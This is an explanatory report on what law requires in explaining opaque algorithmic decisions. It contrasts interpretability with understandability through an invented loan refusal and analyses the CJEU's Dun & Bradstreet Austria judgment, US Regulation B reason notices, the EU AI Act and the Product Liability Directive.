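# Understandability versus interpretability: what legal accountability needs from opaque algorithms

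## What is the difference between understanding an algorithm and interpreting it?

Banks, employers and public authorities use computer systems to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or a rent subsidy. Legal accountability for algorithms is about how courts, regulators and the people affected can make these organisations answer for such decisions. This is difficult because often nobody outside the organisation, and sometimes nobody inside it, can follow how the system got from a person's data to a result.

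An organisation can explain an algorithm's result by describing the system's internal workings. It can also show how the result depends on the data, without describing those workings, by identifying which facts counted and whether other facts would have changed the outcome. Scholars have argued over what the law demands since at least 2016, when the European Union passed its main law on personal data, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). They disagree about whether the GDPR contains a "right to an explanation", and much of that dispute is about what people mean by explaining.

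### A refused loan

An algorithm is a procedure that turns an input into an output by definite steps. Sometimes a programmer writes all the steps. In machine learning, the programmer writes a training procedure that produces a model by adjusting the numbers inside a program until its outputs fit a large collection of past cases. In a neural network, the kind of model that causes most of the trouble, simple units sit in layers, and each computes something like a weighted sum of the numbers it gets from the layer before. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, describe the network as a complex mapping from input to output that training produces by adapting the weights. Nobody picks the individual weights, and a large network has millions of them or more.

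An invented lender will serve as the example from here on. Its trained model scores applicants from 0 to 100, and the lender approves a loan at 60 or above. One applicant has an income of 2,400 euros a month, debts of 9,000 euros, two recorded late payments and 14 months at the present address. The applicant's score is 54, so the lender refuses the loan. In symbols, the model is a function *f*, the applicant's file is the input *x* = (2400, 9000, 2, 14), and the output is *f*(*x*) = 54. The applicant is the affected person, meaning the person about whom the algorithm made or shaped a decision.

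The model produced the score of 54, but the refusal also depended on the cutoff of 60, which people at the lender set. With a cutoff of 50, the same model and file would have led to a loan.

### Where opacity comes from

An algorithm is opaque when the people who must judge it cannot follow how it gets from input to output. The sociologist Jenna Burrell identified three causes of opacity in models, and *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) also applies them to the whole process around a model.

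One cause of opacity is secrecy. In an Australian case that Cobbe and her co-authors cite, an applicant asked how an automated system had calculated rental subsidies but did not find out, because the system belonged to an outside supplier and counted as protected intellectual property. Another cause is lack of technical skill. Someone trained in statistics could make sense of the system, but the affected person and their lawyer have no such training. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *The Black Box is Usually a Choice* adds that whoever oversees the decision may then defer to technical authority they cannot evaluate. The third cause is complexity. The mathematics of a large model does not resemble human reasoning, and even experts with full access fail to follow it.

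The remedy for opacity depends on its cause. A court order can overcome secrecy, and an expert witness can make up for missing skill. Neither does much about complexity, so a court that forces a supplier to hand over a secret model may find that nobody can understand it. Cobbe and colleagues add another kind of opacity, which they call unwitting and which arises when the people who built or bought the system never thought to write down what they did. If nobody at the lender recorded why the cutoff is 60, access to the model will not reveal the reason.

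### Who answers to whom

People tend to use "accountability" for anything good about an institution. Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, gave it a narrower sense in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), which most writers on algorithms have since borrowed. In this sense, accountability is a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct. The forum, which may be a court, a regulator, a parliament or even a journalist, can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

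For Bovens, this last condition, the possibility of a sanction, separates being held to account from merely giving out information. He writes "consequences" because "sanction" sounds too legal. Ombudsmen in many countries have no formal power to punish, but they can be very effective at getting redress. He also denies that transparency is enough, because published information may help a forum but does not oblige any particular body to examine it.

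In the loan example, the actor is the lender, because a model has no conduct to justify. If the lender published its source code and every weight, it would be very transparent but, on Bovens's definition, still accountable to nobody. A lender that publishes nothing but must answer a regulator's questions about refusals, and risks a fine, is accountable to that regulator. Whether its answers are adequate is a separate question, which depends on what the regulator needs to know.

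Bovens had European institutions in mind, not software, and his model fits algorithms imperfectly. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) proposes adding the public that lives with the system as a third party alongside actor and forum, with courts often arbitrating over harms. That seems right for the loan, because the applicant has the grievance but usually no power to question or punish the lender, and has to find a forum that does. *Accountability Capture* (2025) concludes from the model that any record can support accountability if it helps someone give an account to a forum. The definition doesn't limit that account to the machine's inner workings.

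### Two standards, and a muddle of words

Two small programs illustrate the difference. One adds the whole numbers from 1 to 100 one by one, and the other multiplies 100 by 101 and halves the product. Both print 5,050, and they agree for any other upper limit. Someone who knows that each program returns the sum of the whole numbers up to a chosen limit understands both, and can check either by hand without knowing which is which. Interpreting a program, in the sense used here, means knowing which method it follows.

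From here on, *interpretability* means how well a person can follow the internal steps a model takes to compute its output. *Understandability* means how well a person can grasp what a system does with its inputs, without following those steps. For the refused applicant, interpreting the model would mean tracing how four numbers combined into 54, while understanding it would mean knowing which of the four kept the score below 60 and what would have raised it.

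A model can do well on one standard and badly on the other. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, counts logistic regression as interpretable. This statistical method weights each input, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability, and a trained person can follow every step. But Górski also complains that consumers sometimes receive formulas and weights with no account of how these relate to their own situation. Those consumers have the complete mechanism but still don't understand the decision. Conversely, a regulator's staff might learn roughly how a neural network treats late payments by running a few thousand test applications, without looking at its weights.

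Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a survey of about 400 works, call a model understandable when a person can grasp its function without needing an account of its internal structure or how it processes data internally. They treat understandability as the most essential concept in their field and insist that it depends on both the model and the audience. A regulator's statistician and a refused applicant will not find the same things understandable. Montavon and colleagues draw nearly the same distinction. They seek a "functional understanding" of a network, which characterises its behaviour without elucidating its inner workings, rather than a mechanistic one. Although their findings concern the network's inputs, several of their techniques calculate backwards through its layers, so whoever runs them needs the weights.

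Hardly anyone keeps these words distinct. Montavon and his co-authors call their own goal "post-hoc interpretability", which is close to the opposite of the usage above. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues object to careless swapping of "interpretability" and "explainability", but then define interpretability as an ability to explain or give meaning "in understandable terms", without mentioning internal steps. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, finds three rival positions still current: that a model must be interpretable before anyone can explain it, that explainable models are always interpretable but not the reverse, and that the two words mean the same thing. Practitioners are similarly divided. In *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), seven of the 15 people interviewed used the terms interchangeably, and ten took interpretability to mean understanding the model itself, including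 its inner workings.

*What is Interpretability?* (Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, 2020) argues that people ask for explainability when their real complaint is about understanding. It argues that, on the standard philosophical accounts, an explanation is still an explanation when it becomes more complex, though it is harder to understand. On this view, a printout of every multiplication behind the score of 54 would be a perfectly good explanation but useless to the applicant. The paper uses "interpretation" in yet another sense, to mean turning one explanation into a more understandable one.

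The definitions above follow the ten interviewees on interpretability and Barredo Arrieta and colleagues on understandability. *Explanation* keeps its everyday meaning of whatever one person tells another to make a decision clear, whether that comes from understanding the algorithm or interpreting it. A statute that requires an "explanation" therefore does not specify which standard applies.

### What the designers wrote down

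*The Fallacy of Inscrutability* (Kroll, 2018) adds the history of the design to the two things considered so far, the mechanism and the behaviour. Kroll, a computer scientist, borrows two terms from logic. An intensional definition of a collection gives a rule for membership ("the positive even numbers below ten"), while an extensional definition lists the members (2, 4, 6, 8). Extensional understanding of a software system comes from its inputs, its outputs and the outcomes in the world. Intensional understanding comes from knowing what people designed the system to do, how they designed it to do that, and why they chose this design over others.

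The "how" in that formula partly concerns mechanism, so Kroll's pair does not correspond exactly to interpretability and understandability. The "why" is the more useful part here. Kroll would ask who set the requirements, which alternatives they considered and why they rejected them. A competent team records the answers in design documents, specifications and test results, which a reviewer can examine even if nobody can understand the finished system.

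For the lender, the design file might record what counted as a bad loan in the training data, which years the past cases came from, why time at the present address is an input, and who set the cut-off at 60. None of this is in the weights, so a person could interpret the model perfectly and not find it. Test applications would reveal the cut-off but not the reasons for it. In Kroll's example, a model could well learn that the quality of a borrower's clothes goes with income and hence with repayment, but good clothes do not make anyone creditworthy, and a careful review should reject such a model. Even if the correlation is strong and the arithmetic correct, the choice to rely on it is open to objection. A similar question applies to the use of the applicant's 14 months at the present address.

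The well-known American case of COMPAS, a risk score that informs bail decisions, shows how design and behaviour can together explain a system's results. Using only scores and outcomes, journalists at ProPublica found that COMPAS wrongly rated black arrestees as high-risk nearly twice as often as white arrestees. Kroll attributes the disparity to the two groups' different arrest rates, combined with a design requirement that a given score should mean the same risk for everybody. Reading the model's internal steps would have been a less direct way to discover the disparity or its cause.

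Kroll may be too confident that design records exist. He writes that information about design decisions is "always available", but a page earlier he calls badly documented development remarkably common. He also grants that the people who need design information generally do not get it, and that designers have trouble foreseeing how a system will interact with the world, which is why he wants its behaviour measured as well. His larger argument, that policy should never accept a system as unavoidably inscrutable, depends on those records existing. It is safer to claim that design records are a separate object of scrutiny, and that an organisation without them has failed to do something it could have done.

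### Three questions about a decision

In *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017) tried to work out what explanation a court would want for an output such as the score of 54, based on what American law already demands of human decision-makers. Their group met at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center and included lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists. They concluded that a useful explanation lets an observer tell how far a particular input determined or influenced the output, and should answer at least one of three questions.

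*What were the main factors in the decision?* Society often requires decision-makers to consider some factors and ignore others. A judge deciding custody must consider the child's interests, and a prosecutor must disregard race. The applicant would want to see the four inputs in order of weight and to know whether the decision used a fifth.

*Would changing a certain factor have changed the decision?* A factor can play a part without being decisive. If the applicant had paid late once instead of twice, would the score have reached 60? The authors think this question is most helpful when a piece of information has both proper and improper uses.

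*Why did two similar-looking cases get different decisions, or different-looking cases the same one?* A bank may properly treat income as decisive. But if it gives income heavy weight for one applicant and little weight for another who looks much the same, it is being inconsistent, even though each decision might pass on its own.

All three questions are about inputs and outputs, which is why the group's best-known claim is that a legal explanation of a machine's decision doesn't need to trace the flow of bits through the system, just as a person's explanation doesn't need to trace the flow of signals through neurons. In this report's terms, the group holds that the law has so far required understandability. It also proposes formal tests of whether an explanation matches the model it describes.

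The comparison with people is useful, but it describes what the law has required of humans and leaves open what it should require of machines. Doshi-Velez and colleagues recommend a similar standard for now and allow for a different one later. Humans and models also differ in ways that matter in court. A judge can ask a loan officer why she refused an applicant months earlier, and she will have an answer, though it may be false, since people are often wrong about their own reasons. A model can repeat its output for the same input, but only if its designers arranged to keep the input. The three questions also concern only single decisions or pairs of decisions, whereas Doshi-Velez and colleagues accept that some discrimination shows up only in aggregate.

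The questions also require inputs that people have words for, such as the income, debts, late payments and months at an address in the loan example. The pixels of a photograph don't meet this condition, and neither do the tens of thousands of variables that a hospital system may take in where a doctor would simply say "sepsis". Before anyone can ask whether something like sepsis made a difference, someone has to connect the term to the raw data, using examples that record both. This is harder in litigation, because the parties often settle which terms matter only after the event. If the lender never recorded its applicants' ages, a court that suspects age played a part cannot directly check whether some other input was standing in for it.

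## What do the courts and statutes ask for?

In 2017, Doshi-Velez and colleagues could only infer what a court would probably want to know about a machine's decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) had to answer that question on 27 February 2025, when it decided how much a credit-scoring company must tell a person about her score.

### A contract for ten euros a month

In the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator refused to sign or extend a 10-euro-a-month contract with a woman identified as CK. The operator relied on an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which had rated her as not creditworthy enough.

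CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved", the wording of Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR. The agency went to court, claiming that a trade secret protected it from having to say more. It had already told CK her score and that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court held that this did not let her understand how the agency had arrived at the score, and that the agency had broken the GDPR.

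That decision became final, but the agency sent CK nothing more. The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, turned her down because it thought the agency had already told her enough. She then sued the city. Vienna's Administrative Court now had to say exactly what the agency must hand over, so it appointed an expert, who drew up a minimum list:

- the personal data behind each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex
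- the mathematical formula that produced the score
- the value the agency had given CK on each factor
- the intervals within which different data earn the same value (whether a 31-year-old and a 34-year-old count alike, for instance)

The expert also wanted a list of scores that the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check all this.

The expert was asking for nearly everything. CK or a numerate friend could have recalculated the score from the formula, the values and the intervals, so those items amount to interpretability. The other people's scores would have helped explain why similar-looking cases come out differently, which is a separate question that Doshi-Velez and colleagues ask.

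The agency told CK that her credit standing was very good, although it had actually profiled her as someone who could not be trusted to pay 10 euros a month. The Vienna court saw clear signs that the agency's account contradicted the facts, so in 2022 it asked the CJEU whether the GDPR entitles people to an explanation they can verify. The court reasoned that if people could not verify explanations, any company could give out false information and the right to an explanation would be worthless.

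### What the Court decided

The CJEU started with the wording of Article 15, which differs between the EU's languages. The Dutch and Portuguese versions refer to useful information, the Romanian version refers to relevant information, and the words used in the English and German versions can mean either intelligible or valuable. The Court decided that all these meanings apply together. To interpret "logic", it looked to the Czech and Polish versions, whose words translate as "procedure" and "principles", and it used those two terms for the rest of the judgment.

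The Court then turned to the purpose of the right. Article 22 of the GDPR lets a person who receives a fully automated decision express a view on it and contest it. The Court reasoned that nobody can do either properly without understanding the reasons for the decision. In paragraph 57 it therefore found "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism functioned and of the result. Before the AI Act's adoption, AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, had noted that the balance of opinion seemed to have shifted towards such a right after an adviser to the Court read Article 15 as covering both the method of calculation and the reasons for a result. The judgment settles for national courts that the right exists.

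The next few paragraphs of the judgment suggest that explaining how "the mechanism" functions requires understandability rather than interpretability, although the phrase sounds like a demand for the latter. Under paragraph 58, the company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data to reach the particular result. Under paragraph 59, it cannot meet that duty merely by sending a complex formula or describing every step in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible. Górski's consumers, who received formulas and weights with no link to their own situation, would therefore have grounds for a claim. The Court held that a formula alone is not an explanation, though it did not forbid the agency to include one.

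Paragraph 60 draws on guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities, under which companies should find simple ways to explain the rationale or criteria behind a decision but need not disclose the full algorithm. Paragraph 61 adds that the person must be able to understand which of her data the company used, and that complexity does not excuse a company from explaining.

Paragraph 62 probably matters most in practice. The Court wrote that, for profiling like CK's, a national court could find it sufficient to tell the person how far different data would have led to a different result. The lender in the loan example might write: "With one late payment instead of two, your score would have been 61 and we would have approved the loan." That answers the second question in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, whether changing a factor would have changed the decision, and the lender can write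 it without mentioning the model's weights.

The paragraph is cautiously worded, though. A national court "could" find such information sufficient, but it might also require more or accept something else. The CJEU also didn't specify which variations a company must report. A lender could truthfully tell the applicant that an income of 9,000 euros a month would have got her the loan, even if that information didn't help her.

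Paragraphs 63 to 65 deal with the contradiction in CK's papers. If the agency never gave her the profile it had sent to the phone operator, her right of access covers that profile too. The agency must also explain why the profile differed from the "equal weighting" result. A company therefore cannot explain one version of its model and use another to make decisions. Paragraph 66 answers the whole group of questions by repeating the formula about procedure and principles.

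Under paragraph 74 of the CJEU's judgment, a company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's personal data must give the material to the data protection authority or the court. That body weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The CJEU held that member states may not fix the result in advance, as Austrian law had done by generally ruling out access wherever it would compromise a business secret.

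In the first section's terms, the GDPR therefore requires understandability. Interpretability is not enough for the affected person, and a national court may decide that she does not need it for profiling like CK's.

### Who checks that the explanation is true?

The Vienna court had asked whether information is "meaningful" only if the person can find out whether the company actually based its decision on it. The CJEU gave a single answer to this question and the ones about content. Because a company must explain what it actually applied, a false explanation breaks the law. In that answer, the court did not explain how CK could discover that an explanation is false.

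Paragraph 63 is the closest the Court came to addressing whether people can verify an explanation, but it concerns verifying their personal data. CK may check that the agency has her correct date of birth, but that doesn't show her whether it had the weight the agency claims. The Court's press release, *CJEU's Automated credit assessment (2025)*, describes an explanation that lets the person "understand and challenge" the decision and does not mention verification.

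CK had grounds for suspicion only because the agency's account was clumsy. If it had sent her a poor score and a plausible invented reason, nothing in her papers would have contradicted it. The loan applicant is in the same position when the lender tells her that one fewer late payment would have brought her to 61. She cannot run the model on an altered file, and testing the claim with a second application would mean lying on it. American judges have disagreed over a related worry. A federal court let Houston's teachers pursue a claim over performance scores they could not verify, while Wisconsin's Supreme Court, in the Loomis case, accepted the use at sentencing of a risk score calculated by a secret method.

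Paragraph 74 is of limited help. The Vienna court had asked whether an authority or court could take the secret material and independently check that the explanation matched it, but the CJEU answered only the part of the question about weighing interests. The duty to hand over material also arises only when a company claims that something needs protection, so a company that claims no secret and sends a short, false explanation does not trigger it.

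Data protection authorities have a general power under Article 58 of the GDPR to demand whatever information they need, and a judge who has been given the formula to carry out the weighing exercise would surely not ignore an obvious mismatch. Authorities and courts can therefore check, but the judgment does not require either to run even one case through the model, so the affected person has to hope that one of them will.

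The judgment also leaves open who must explain the cutoff, which the Court was not asked to decide. Article 15(1)(h) applies to decisions made without human involvement, and in CK's case the scoring company owed the explanation even though the phone operator refused CK. That follows from the Court's 2023 SCHUFA ruling, which the legal news service Mondaq summarises as treating a score itself as an automated decision if another firm "draws strongly" on it. But if an agency calculates the score and a lender picks the cutoff, the agency can explain its part completely and the applicant still won't know why 54 was too low.

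### American reasons for refusing credit

Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, an American statute against discrimination in lending, has required creditors that refuse an application to state specific reasons or tell the applicant of the right to ask for them. Regulation B sets out the detailed rules. As quoted in a post on the bankers' forum BankersOnline, it treats internal policy or failure to reach a qualifying score as an insufficient reason, so the lender in the example could not give "score 54, minimum 60" as its only explanation.

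The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency in charge of the regulation, publishes an official commentary on it. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the creditor actually considered or scored. The creditor must name any factor that was a principal reason for the refusal, even if the applicant cannot see what it has to do with repaying a loan, such as the age of a car. The CFPB thinks that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help anyone.

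The notice can still contain very little detail. A creditor need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it may write "length of residence" rather than "too short a period of residence". Most people will guess that the residence was too short, but they might not guess whether a car was too old or too new.

The commentary also suggests how to pick the principal reasons from a credit score. One accepted method compares the applicant, factor by factor, with the average for people who only just passed. Another compares the applicant with the average for everybody who applied. Suppose the lender used an old-fashioned scorecard, in which each factor earns points and the points add up to the score:

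| | Income | Debts | Late payments | Time at address | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The refused applicant | 20 | 15 | 9 | 10 | 54 |
| Average of those who just passed | 21 | 16 | 14 | 10 | 61 |
| Average of all applicants | 27 | 17 | 14 | 13 | 71 |

Compared with applicants who just passed, the applicant loses the most points for late payments, where she is 5 behind, and she loses no more than 1 point on any other factor. Compared with all applicants, she is 7 points behind on income and 5 behind on late payments. The leading reason for the same file and score therefore depends on the comparison, and the creditor may use either one. An applicant may give up if the stated reason is income, but wait a year and try again if it is late payments.

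Both methods depend on each factor having its own points. In a neural network, the effect of a late payment can depend on income, debts and every other input, so there may be no separate points to compare. The commentary also allows any other method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of these two, but it is unclear what that means for a model to which neither applies. The creditor has to estimate each factor's contribution, and different ways of estimating it may give different answers.

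The American duty covers more decisions than the European one because it applies whether a machine or a loan officer refuses the loan. If an application passes the scoring stage and an officer then rejects it, the lender must draw its reasons from what the officer reviewed. But the applicant learns only the main factors, while under paragraph 62 of the CJEU's judgment she might also learn what would have changed the outcome. Neither rule gives her other people's results, so she cannot tell whether the lender treated a similar applicant better. An American notice must be accurate, but the applicant has no more means of testing it than CK had.

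### What remains of the federal guidance

For a few years, American lenders also had direct instructions about complex models. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB took the position that a creditor could not excuse a missing or vague reason by claiming that its algorithm was too complicated. Under *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), lenders using AI could not rely on the checklist of reasons in the agency's sample form if it failed to identify the real reasons. The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025 and includes them on its *Withdrawn Guidance* list.

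The withdrawal had a limited effect because the circulars were policy statements addressed to enforcement agencies, and the regulation they interpreted is still in place. In a copy that the website CustomsMobile last checked in August 2026, Appendix C to Regulation B still requires a creditor that considers only references from banks to write "insufficient bank references" rather than tick the nearby "insufficient credit references" on the form. The commentary still contains the duty to name the factors actually scored, which was the basis for the argument about complex algorithms. But lenders have lost a clear warning, and they may reasonably suspect that the CFPB is less keen to pursue them over this.

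In April 2026 the CFPB also amended Regulation B. *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Orrick, lists three principal changes, effective from 21 July. The CFPB removed the provisions supporting liability for practices that unintentionally harm a protected group, narrowed a rule against discouraging applicants, and restricted some special credit programmes. None of these concerns notices of refusal, so an American applicant can still demand reasons. But it has become harder to use this regulation against a model that gives innocent-looking reasons but produces unequal results across groups.

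Bank supervisors have loosened their guidance too. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other bank regulators on 17 April, replaced guidance from 2011. Validators, who check a model before and during its use, may find "interpretability measures" practical for some models, but the guidance presents these as only one option, alongside comparison with other models. The regulators accept that an outside supplier may withhold its code, data or methodology, but they still ask the bank to develop an understanding of the product.

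None of this guidance is binding, and a bank will not face supervisory criticism merely for ignoring it, although supervisors can still act against violations of law and unsafe practices. The regulators excluded generative AI and AI agents as too new and fast-changing. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, one of the three regulators, announced at the same time that it was rescinding its 1997 guide to examining credit-scoring models. All this guidance addresses the risk of financial harm from models and was never meant to give refused applicants an explanation.

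In late 2026, a lender that uses a complex model has the same duty to its applicants as before, but less official advice about how to meet it.

### Who gets what under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, splits the account of a system among several recipients. Under the Act, a provider develops a system and puts it on the market or into service, and a deployer uses it. A lender that buys a scoring model is a deployer, and one that builds its own is both. The strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists many of these by field of use, including assessing people's creditworthiness.

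Article 13 requires the provider to make the system transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply clear instructions covering the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks, how to read the logs that another article requires, and, where applicable, what information the system can provide to help explain an output. "Interpret" here refers to the output, so a loan officer should be able to tell what a score of 54 means and when to distrust it, but she does not need to follow the model's internal steps to do so.

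Article 86 gives the affected person a right to an explanation from the deployer. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 86* page requires "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right covers decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It does not cover systems for critical infrastructure.

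Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already grant the same right, so after CK's case it mainly reaches decisions in which a human takes part. The GDPR's right depends on a decision being fully automated, or on a score that somebody else relies on heavily. Under Article 86, it is enough that the deployer decided "on the basis of" the system's output, as a loan officer does when she looks at the score and then uses her own judgement. "The main elements" of her decision ought to include the cutoff and anything she added herself. The European consumer organisation BEUC (2026) argues that the explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively, which is the purpose the CJEU found in the GDPR. Article 86 does not mention that purpose or specify how to verify an explanation.

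*Article 74* of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to give market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce the Act, full access to a system's documentation and to the data sets used to train, validate and test it, as far as the authorities need them for their work. For a regulated lender, this authority is normally the financial supervisor.

An authority can get source code only as a last resort. It must make a reasoned request, need the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and have first exhausted testing and checks based on the data and documentation, or found them insufficient. The legislators thus assumed that an authority can learn most of what it needs without the code. Oddly, Article 74 mentions source code but not the weights, which hold whatever a model learned in training. A supervisor might therefore get the code of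 the lender's network and find nothing in it about late payments.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, added some powers. The Commission's AI Office may order companies to give access to the systems it supervises directly, explain them, and keep relevant data. During an inspection, its officials may question staff. Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality authorities, may obtain information held under the Act "in accessible language" through the market surveillance authority. By giving authorities access to staff and documents, these powers could reveal the kind of design reasons that Kroll wants on record.

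### Did the right to an explanation move too?

The same regulation postponed much of the Act. Most Annex III duties now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Duties for high-risk AI inside products that have their own safety laws start on 2 August 2028.

The amendment changes the application date for Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, which summaries tend to describe imprecisely as "the high-risk rules". Article 13 is in Section 2, so its date moved. Articles 74 and 86 are in Chapter IX, which gets no new date, so the Act's general date applies to them. That date is still 2 August 2026 in the amended text on ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* page. The law firm Steptoe also reads the amendment as leaving unchanged every date that it does not specifically address. Formally, then, the right to an explanation in Article 86 has applied since August.

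Whether anyone can use it yet is much less clear. Article 111 contains a transitional rule for systems that were on the market or in service before the high-risk chapter begins to apply. For those systems, the Act binds "operators" only if the design changes significantly from that date onwards. The definitions in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) count deployers among the operators. Every credit model in use today was, necessarily, in service before December 2027. Read literally, Article 111 exempts the lender from Article 86 until it redesigns its model after that date, which it may never do. (Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.)

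A second obstacle is that Article 86 covers "high-risk" systems listed in Annex III, and the rule that classifies a system as high-risk is in the part that moved.

The opposite reading has some support. The legislators reviewed each date and left this one unchanged, and it would be strange to have a right in force for 16 months that nobody can invoke. A court might therefore confine the transitional rule to the technical duties in Chapter III. But the rule refers to "this Regulation" without any such limit, so a refused applicant would be unwise to rely on Article 86 alone in December 2026. The GDPR gives her a safer claim, provided the decision was automated enough.

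Article 74 has a milder form of the same problem. An authority may ask for source code only to assess compliance with the requirements in Section 2 of Chapter III, and those requirements do not apply to Annex III systems until December 2027.

### When the product injures someone

The new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, addresses opacity in claims for compensation for harm from defective products, which include software and AI systems. It applies to products marketed from 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive still applies to older ones. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of private data. It does not cover the refused loan, because neither purely financial loss nor discrimination by itself counts as damage.

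In another invented case, a trained model sets the dose in an insulin pump. A patient collapses after an overdose and sues the manufacturer. She must still prove that the pump was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. If the model is opaque, she could fail to prove the defect or causation, because she would have to show what went wrong inside the model.

Article 9 of the directive first requires her to present enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. The court must then order the manufacturer to disclose the relevant evidence it has, limited to what is necessary and proportionate and with trade secrets protected. The court may also require the manufacturer to make this evidence easily accessible and understandable, if the cost and effort are proportionate, so handing over a mass of log files may not be enough.

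Article 10 then eases the burden of proof. If the manufacturer fails to disclose what it must, the court presumes that the pump was defective. It also presumes a defect if the patient shows an obvious malfunction in ordinary use or a breach of mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm. Once a defect is established, and the damage is typical of such a defect, the court presumes that the defect caused it.

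The presumption most relevant to opaque models applies even if the manufacturer has disclosed everything properly. The court must presume a defect or causal link if the patient shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for her to prove. The directive's preamble gives machine learning as an example of such complexity, along with a causal link that a claimant could prove only by explaining the inner workings of an AI system. The patient doesn't have to explain those workings to show that proof would be excessively difficult. The manufacturer may rebut any of these presumptions.

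This seems to me the cleverest treatment of complexity in any of these laws, because it does not depend on anybody's explanation being good.

The patient can win even if nobody understands the model. The manufacturer, which chose the model, bears that risk. To rebut the presumption, it will need evidence about how the pump behaves, and perhaps a model it can read. The directive leaves the choice of model to the manufacturer and makes it pay if that choice leaves it unable to rebut the presumption.

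### The rules side by side

| Rule | Who receives the account | What it must contain | Are internal workings required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h), after *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* | The affected person; allegedly secret material goes to the authority or court | The procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data; how far different data would have changed the result may suffice | No, and a formula alone is not enough |
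| Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B (US) | The refused applicant | The principal reasons, naming the factors actually considered or scored | No, nor how or why a factor counted |
| AI Act, Article 13 (Annex III systems: from 2 December 2027) | The deployer | Instructions, limits and accuracy, and what the deployer needs to interpret the output | No |
| AI Act, Article 86 (formally from 2 August 2026) | The affected person | The system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision | No |
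| AI Act, Article 74 (formally from 2 August 2026) | The market surveillance authority | Documentation and the training, validation and testing data | Source code only, as a last resort |
| Product Liability Directive, Articles 9 and 10 (products marketed from 9 December 2026) | The injured claimant and the court | Relevant evidence, in understandable form if the court so orders | Not as such; a court may order relevant evidence about them, or presume defect and causation |

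## What does inspecting the inputs reveal?

Input inspection means checking which data entered a decision or trained a model, whether they were correct, and whether the law allowed their use. Inputs are usually the easiest part of an opaque algorithm to check, because an inspector can see that a date of birth is wrong, or that a lender gives its model the applicant's religion, without following the model's calculations.

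An inspector can check three things: the facts in one person's file, the variables the model takes in, and the past cases it learned from, together with the outcome it learned to predict. Each check catches mistakes that the others miss, and an inspector who can do one may not have access to the material for the others.

### The namesake's late payment

The refused applicant's file contains two late payments. Suppose that one of them belongs to a stranger with the same name.

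Reviewing the lender's list of variables would not reveal this error, because "number of late payments" is a lawful variable with an obvious bearing on whether people repay. The training data could also be good, since the error is in one entry of one file. The applicant is best placed to spot it because she knows when she paid, and she needs no statistics or access to the model to do so. She can object that the 2 is wrong, but she will struggle to prove it without a date and the name of the creditor.

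Errors in credit files are common. *The Input Fallacy* (Gillis, 2022) cites a 2012 US Federal Trade Commission report in which 21% of sampled consumers had a confirmed error in at least one of three credit reports. The figure does not measure how many of them lost a loan because of an error.

The GDPR gives the applicant a right to see her personal data. But *A Governance Framework for Algorithmic Accountability and Transparency* (Koene, Clifton and colleagues, 2019) points out that this right does not extend to statistics about large groups, which may have played an important part in the decision. If the lender's model also uses the average default rate for her postcode, she may never see that number, and she could hardly check it if she did.

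### Which variables, and why those?

An inspector checks the list of inputs by going through a system's design or code to establish everything the model receives when it makes a decision. In a study for the European Parliament's research service, Koene and colleagues think this check is useful for deciding whether a system complies with the law. For example, a system that never receives a person's race or gender may be incapable of discriminating directly on those grounds. The researchers also warn that the list gives little insight into how the system behaves.

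For each variable, the inspector has to ask whether the law permits it, which is often easy to answer, and whether it is relevant. Relevance is harder to judge because a machine-learning training procedure keeps a variable if it helps predict the outcome, and nobody has to explain why it helps. The applicant's 14 months at her present address might suggest an unsettled life, or she might have moved for a better job. Gillis and Spiess (2019), in *Big Data and Discrimination*, note that any rule against variables with no logical connection to default would have to rely on intuition, since we do not know what causes default.

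### A secret score in Wisconsin

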